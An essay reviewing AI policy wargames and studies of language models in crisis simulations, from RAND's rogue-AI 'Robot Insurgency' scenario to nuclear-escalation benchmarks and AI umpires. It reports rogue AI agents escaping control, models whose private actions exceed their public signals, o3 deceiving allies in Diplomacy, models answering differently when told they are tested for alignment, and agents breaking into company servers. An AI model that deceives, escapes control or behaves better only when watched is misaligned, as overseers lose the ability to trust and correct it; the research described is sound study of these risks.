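The format is easy to repeat. Rich Girven, writing about the series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the later total in the hundreds. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. The series is based on the view that AGI is too uncertain for governments to manage mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to crises, which officials can at least rehearse.

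*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have taken over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

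Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times in 2025. Before the second briefing, the participants' recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise in case Beijing also moved against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had escaped control, they thought they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. It would be hard to prepare for war with China while seeking its close cooperation, so participants in all four runs wanted faster ways to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source.

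They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Participants had no detailed list of what to unplug first, so they used the homeland security department's general list of critical sectors.

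After the second briefing, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All four groups also thought Washington should set up a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted people to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks through which the government hoped to organise all this.

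The request for better attribution is not very surprising, because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants how to respond to the uncertainty. The conflict between the possible responses is a more useful finding, since anyone can check it by comparing the plans. Smith and colleagues also list seven missing capabilities and five plans that participants wanted. This list is harder to use because participants could ask for everything without giving anything up, whereas a real government would have to choose.

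The participants also did not find out whether their decisions were good. The AI agents have spread by the second briefing whatever the committee recommended in the first, so by Rubel's test the exercise is closer to a structured discussion than to a wargame. Smith and colleagues propose a good remedy: running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. If a group that can trace the attack within hours still cannot agree on a response, faster attribution is less useful than the first four groups believed.

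The mix of participants also varied widely between runs. Seventeen of the 50 were current or former government officials, and eleven of those were in the same run. In another run, nine of the twelve were junior analysts. Agreement across all four groups therefore doesn't depend on one kind of participant, but it is only limited evidence of what a real Principals Committee would do.

Another scenario in the series shows that an exercise's results can depend heavily on who takes part. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried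 most about AGI safety would have given up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Both groups had the same briefing, so they split largely because of beliefs they already held, much as the mathematicians and social scientists at RAND had disagreed over nuclear weapons decades earlier. An organiser could probably get either recommendation by choosing whom to invite. The exercise is more useful for finding the question that divides the participants, which analysts can then study outside the game. Here, that question was whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

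### Cabinets and committees

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has funded and praised, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet can at first put pressure on the developer, but it loses that leverage when another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, which has few safeguards and which anyone can download and run.

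Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They also could not independently judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in the answer. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

The delay is better evidence than a list of wishes because, like the officers' messages in Rubel's example, it really happened, even though the crisis was simulated. The three sessions cannot show how much damage such a delay would cause, but a government can set its thresholds without knowing that.

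These exercises do not include an opponent who reacts to what the officials do. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one that did, with an AI agent playing China against an American side. The agent first disrupted the contractors that the American military relies on for transport and supplies. While the Americans tried to defend many systems at once, it moved to logistics software they had left undefended and began to corrupt the data used to forecast demand and route cargo. Corrupted data can do more harm than a broken system, because people may keep using it. The Americans could have thought of this move, but a script written in advance could not have exploited the particular gap they left.

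### What pandemic exercises achieved

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of an exercise, with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. Pandemic exercises led to similar requests long before Covid-19, so it is possible to check what came of them.

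Dark Winter, which a Johns Hopkins University centre and its partners held in June 2001, began with a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The country had about 12 million doses of vaccine, far too few, and federal and state officials argued about who had the authority to act. Within months the real government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came in between, so the effect of Dark Winter is as hard to isolate as that of Proud Prophet. Critics thought the designers had made smallpox spread too fast by assuming that each patient would infect ten others.

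Johns Hopkins held two more exercises shortly before Covid-19. Clade X, in May 2018, simulated an outbreak of an engineered virus, and its organisers recommended that the United States learn to produce vaccines against new diseases in months instead of years. Event 201, in October 2019, simulated a new coronavirus that spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan within weeks. A coronavirus was an obvious choice for the exercise because two others, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly epidemics, so the resemblance was not foresight about Covid-19.

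The exercises were good at identifying problems. At Event 201, officials and business leaders discussed shortages of medical supplies, restrictions on travel and trade, and false information, all of which became serious in 2020. Crimson Contagion, the US health department's own exercise, ended in August 2019. Its draft report that October described confusion among federal agencies about who was in charge and a national shortage of supplies. Both problems remained a few months later. Exercises don't provide money to fix what they find, and a few months would have been too short to fix much even with funding.

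South Korea had a better experience with an exercise in December 2019, when its disease-control agency rehearsed its response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. The agency's experts worked out how they would identify and test for a new coronavirus. Weeks later they had to do so for real, and they credited the exercise with saving time. The country's reforms to disease control after a MERS outbreak in 2015 probably mattered more. Still, the exercise involved the people who would have to carry out the tests, and their task was small enough to finish.

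Event 201's designers also made a large error when they ruled out any vaccine in the first year. Regulators began to authorise Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A government that took the scenario as a forecast would have invested too little in vaccines. Playing the game could not expose this mistake, just as playing the SIGMA games could not establish what effect bombing would have.

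Pandemic exercises are most comparable to AI exercises in what happens afterwards. Backup systems for water and power, shutdown procedures and a channel to Beijing have to exist before an AI crisis, just as stocks of masks had to exist before a pandemic. In both cases, private companies own much of what the government would need. The record on pandemics gives little reason to expect that a report listing the gaps will get them filled, unless a particular agency has the task and the money.

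The comparison with pandemic exercises holds less well for the content of the exercises. Designers of a pandemic exercise can take rates of infection and death from earlier outbreaks, and epidemiologists can challenge their choices, as they did with smallpox. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents that escape control. Health officials also knew before Covid-19 that tests and vaccines can work against viruses, whereas the participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a way to counterattack a rogue AI without knowing whether an effective one was possible. Unlike a virus, which evolves but does not plan, a capable AI might hide, copy itself elsewhere or read the government's published response plan. Preparations that don't depend on guessing its behaviour, such as manual controls for a water plant, are therefore a safer choice, and would also help after an attack by a state or criminals.

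## Language models as players and umpires

Researchers use language models in wargames for different purposes. Some study how the models behave, because officials may soon consult them in a crisis. Some use them as substitutes for human players, who are hard to gather for even a dozen runs. Others use them to help run games for people. When a model launches nuclear weapons in a game, the result shows how it responds to those instructions and rules, which matters to anyone who might consult it, but doesn't show what a president would do.

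In an early study of the models' own behaviour, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in a simulated two-week crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and that none de-escalated as the crisis went on. GPT-4-Base, the only model its developer had not trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. Elbaum and Panter then reran the game with a single small model. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before each move added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They take this as a reason for less alarm,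 but if a sentence or two can reduce escalation this much, a careless sentence could presumably increase it.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people directly. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the models and experts agreed. All three models were more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let a new AI weapon do the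 targeting.

The models' deliberations resembled the experts' even less. Each model wrote a discussion among six team members, who made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt required them to argue before reaching agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the models' choices. This is a serious fault in a substitute for people, because a model that plays every team alike would miss splits like the one between RAND's mathematicians and social scientists. Newer models may do better, and Lamparth and colleagues expect at least the discussions to improve.

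Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then write their orders in secret, tests whether a model can bargain. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a separate planning system, and over 40 games in an online league it scored more than twice the human average. Later players have often been general-purpose models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Mukobi and colleagues, changed the scoring to award countries points for spending on their own people rather than on armies. The models cooperated well but were easy to exploit. When the media company Every had models play a more conventional version in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its allies.

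Simulating a real war gives researchers an outcome to compare the game with, but the models have been trained on accounts of the war. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A simulation that follows the real course of a war may therefore show only that the model has memorized it. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, propose starting from the exact historical record and altering it step by step until the model stops reproducing what really happened.

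### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

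Payne could measure deception because signals were kept separate from actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but around the threshold of nuclear use, 70 per cent of its moves went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. It exceeded its signals at both low and high levels, so its opponents never learned when to believe it.

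The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Model | Nuclear use or beyond | Threat against cities or beyond | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the line for nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, the figure that made headlines. But two of the actions above that line on Payne's ladder are threats against cities, so a side could apparently cross it without firing a weapon.

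The last column also needs careful reading because Payne gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming something more violent. Only the side that made the move would know it was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the briefing, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

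Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Excluding its game against itself, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons towards the front when there was no deadline, but went as far as threatening cities when there was one. Claude did better without deadlines, winning all six of those games but only two of the six with one. As Payne acknowledges, these results don't isolate the effect of time, because the deadlines came with different stories. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included an expected first strike and a plot to overthrow the player's government. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would separate the effect of time from that of the story.

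No model chose any of the eight concessions, which began with a symbolic gesture of restraint and included proposing a ceasefire. The most accommodating move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules of his game explain part of it. Each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a side with enough territory won. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. A threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. In several briefings, players also read that backing down would lose them their allies or invite challenges around the world. Human teams with the same briefings and scoring might also have refused to concede, but Payne had none for comparison.

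### Where the escalation comes from

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini had escalated to threatening cities by the time their game ended on turn 16. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which held until restraint meant certain defeat. GPT-4-Base's behaviour in the earlier study fits this idea, but one model without such training is weak evidence.

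In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, varied which country was making the decision, and asked each question five times. The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

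But the models were also inconsistent. All five repeats gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some repeats but not others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect those governments' real policies. A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not predict its other answers. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

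These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The gap between that and 95 per cent is still large, but smaller than the gap between the two studies' headline figures.

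Panda and Reddie think the models learned to escalate from their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that do not appear in the training texts.

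*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some indirect support. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. With victory already assured, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. A further test varied the languages of the prompt and the reasoning separately. With the prompt in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English but in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The goal and the rules were the same each time, so the language of the reasoning made the difference. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, but Touchent could not inspect the training texts, and a company's safety training might instead work differently in different languages. Five of the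 nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

League and Dawson suspect that whether models use nuclear weapons depends on the goal the game sets. In their game, models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. At first the models also set their own aims, and they avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

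League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they are cautious about comparing their results with Payne's. Their game lacked both his set goals and his list of moves, so either difference could explain the peaceful outcomes. Their last two versions make a better comparison, because the models wrote their own moves in both and the new goal is the only change League and Dawson mention between the version that stayed peaceful and the one that did not.

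The goal very likely has some effect, since escalating may be good play for a model ordered to win a game that counts only territory. Yet GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently under identical orders. For now, the most plausible explanation is that goals and scoring push models towards escalation, while training determines how soon they escalate. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one model, varying the goal and the format of the moves separately. Repeating those runs with a second model would show whether both parts of this explanation are right.

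Such an experiment would also have to control for whether the models treat it as a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to order a full-scale war, given forecasts of its success, popularity, casualties and cost. The average answer was 20.7. When the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", every model's average fell, and the overall average dropped to 7.3. The chance of success had been the strongest influence on 17 of the models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths were the strongest influence on 12.

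Chupilkin does not claim that the models were hiding anything, and the sentence may have worked as a plain instruction to consider human values. It still creates a problem for wargames, because a model might behave better in a game it takes for a safety test than it would when advising an official, or worse in one it takes for harmless play. Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game because several models would not answer when he asked directly.

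### Wargames without people

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames. They regard a wargame as a way to study how people think under strategic pressure, so it needs human players. League and Dawson would replace "people" with "decision-makers" in that definition, because officials will increasingly decide with AI's help and may leave some decisions to it entirely. The two pairs disagree less about evidence than about what "wargame" means. Both accept that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight.

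The first of the three premises for learning from a game is that players choose roughly as the real decision-makers would. If a government plans to use a particular model with particular instructions, that model is the real participant and doesn't need to resemble a human. But if the aim is to predict what a cabinet would do, somebody has to show that the model chooses as a cabinet would, and the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is not encouraging.

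Running a game many times doesn't correct for a model's biases, because every copy of the model shares them. A thousand runs only measure more precisely how one unusual player behaves. Games between models also leave out what may become the most common case, in which a person has to decide whether to follow a model's advice, so studying that case requires human players.

### Opponents and umpires

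Panda and Reddie see more promise in models as assistants. A model can draft a scenario and the news that players receive between rounds, prepare answers to their likely questions, and search hundreds of pages of debrief notes for places where a team's stated reasons don't fit its decisions. People can check most of this work before using it. Checking is harder when the model plays the enemy or rules on moves during the game.

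*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025 to test a language model as the enemy. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries faced ChatGPT, which played Russia over five turns. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT blocked the way with armed coastguard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil, released staged footage and began deniable undersea operations. Some of the attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. An organiser would want a good human opponent to split an alliance in this way.

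The attachés and outside experts on Russia found ChatGPT's behaviour coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, and it showed none of the volatility or personal provocation that the experts associate with Vladimir Putin. At one point it proposed an environmental conference that served no visible Russian purpose. It also gave poor reasons for its choices, which made it hard for the attachés to work out what Russia wanted.

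Wolfe traces part of this restraint to the prompt, which penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. Payne's scoring rewarded the more forceful side, and his models used nuclear weapons. The two tests used different models and very different crises, so they don't prove that the incentives caused the difference in behaviour, but an organiser could plausibly make the enemy reckless or cautious by changing a few lines of the prompt. The institute also had no human team play Russia for comparison. Its test shows that a model can give experienced officers difficult problems, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Moscow would pose the same ones.

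Using a model as umpire revives the Prussian argument about rigid and free adjudication. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how the choice between them affects outcomes. He took 378 player actions from nine scripted games about a real incident of July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Players stated their odds of success, the umpire turned these into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every die roll and changed only the umpire. In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

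Epstein then had the same AI umpires rule on the same actions again. When the umpires could adjust the rulebook's number, 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes changed, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when they set the number themselves. At the higher rate, about six of the 42 actions in a game would turn out differently on a second ruling, and in a live game each changed result would also affect what the players did next. Replacing one company's model with another's raised the share of changed outcomes by only about three percentage points, a difference too small for nine games to confirm.

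A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. Organisers who look only at totals could easily miss the reversals. The rulebook is consistent but not necessarily right, because it starts from the player's own estimate of the odds, and a player who exaggerates gets an easier target.

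Epstein did not ask human umpires to rule twice on the same actions, so his figures don't show that AI umpires are less consistent than people. AI umpires are at least easier to check, because organisers can have them rule on every move several times and see which conclusions stay the same. One of the four published findings from his exercise was based on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often it appeared.
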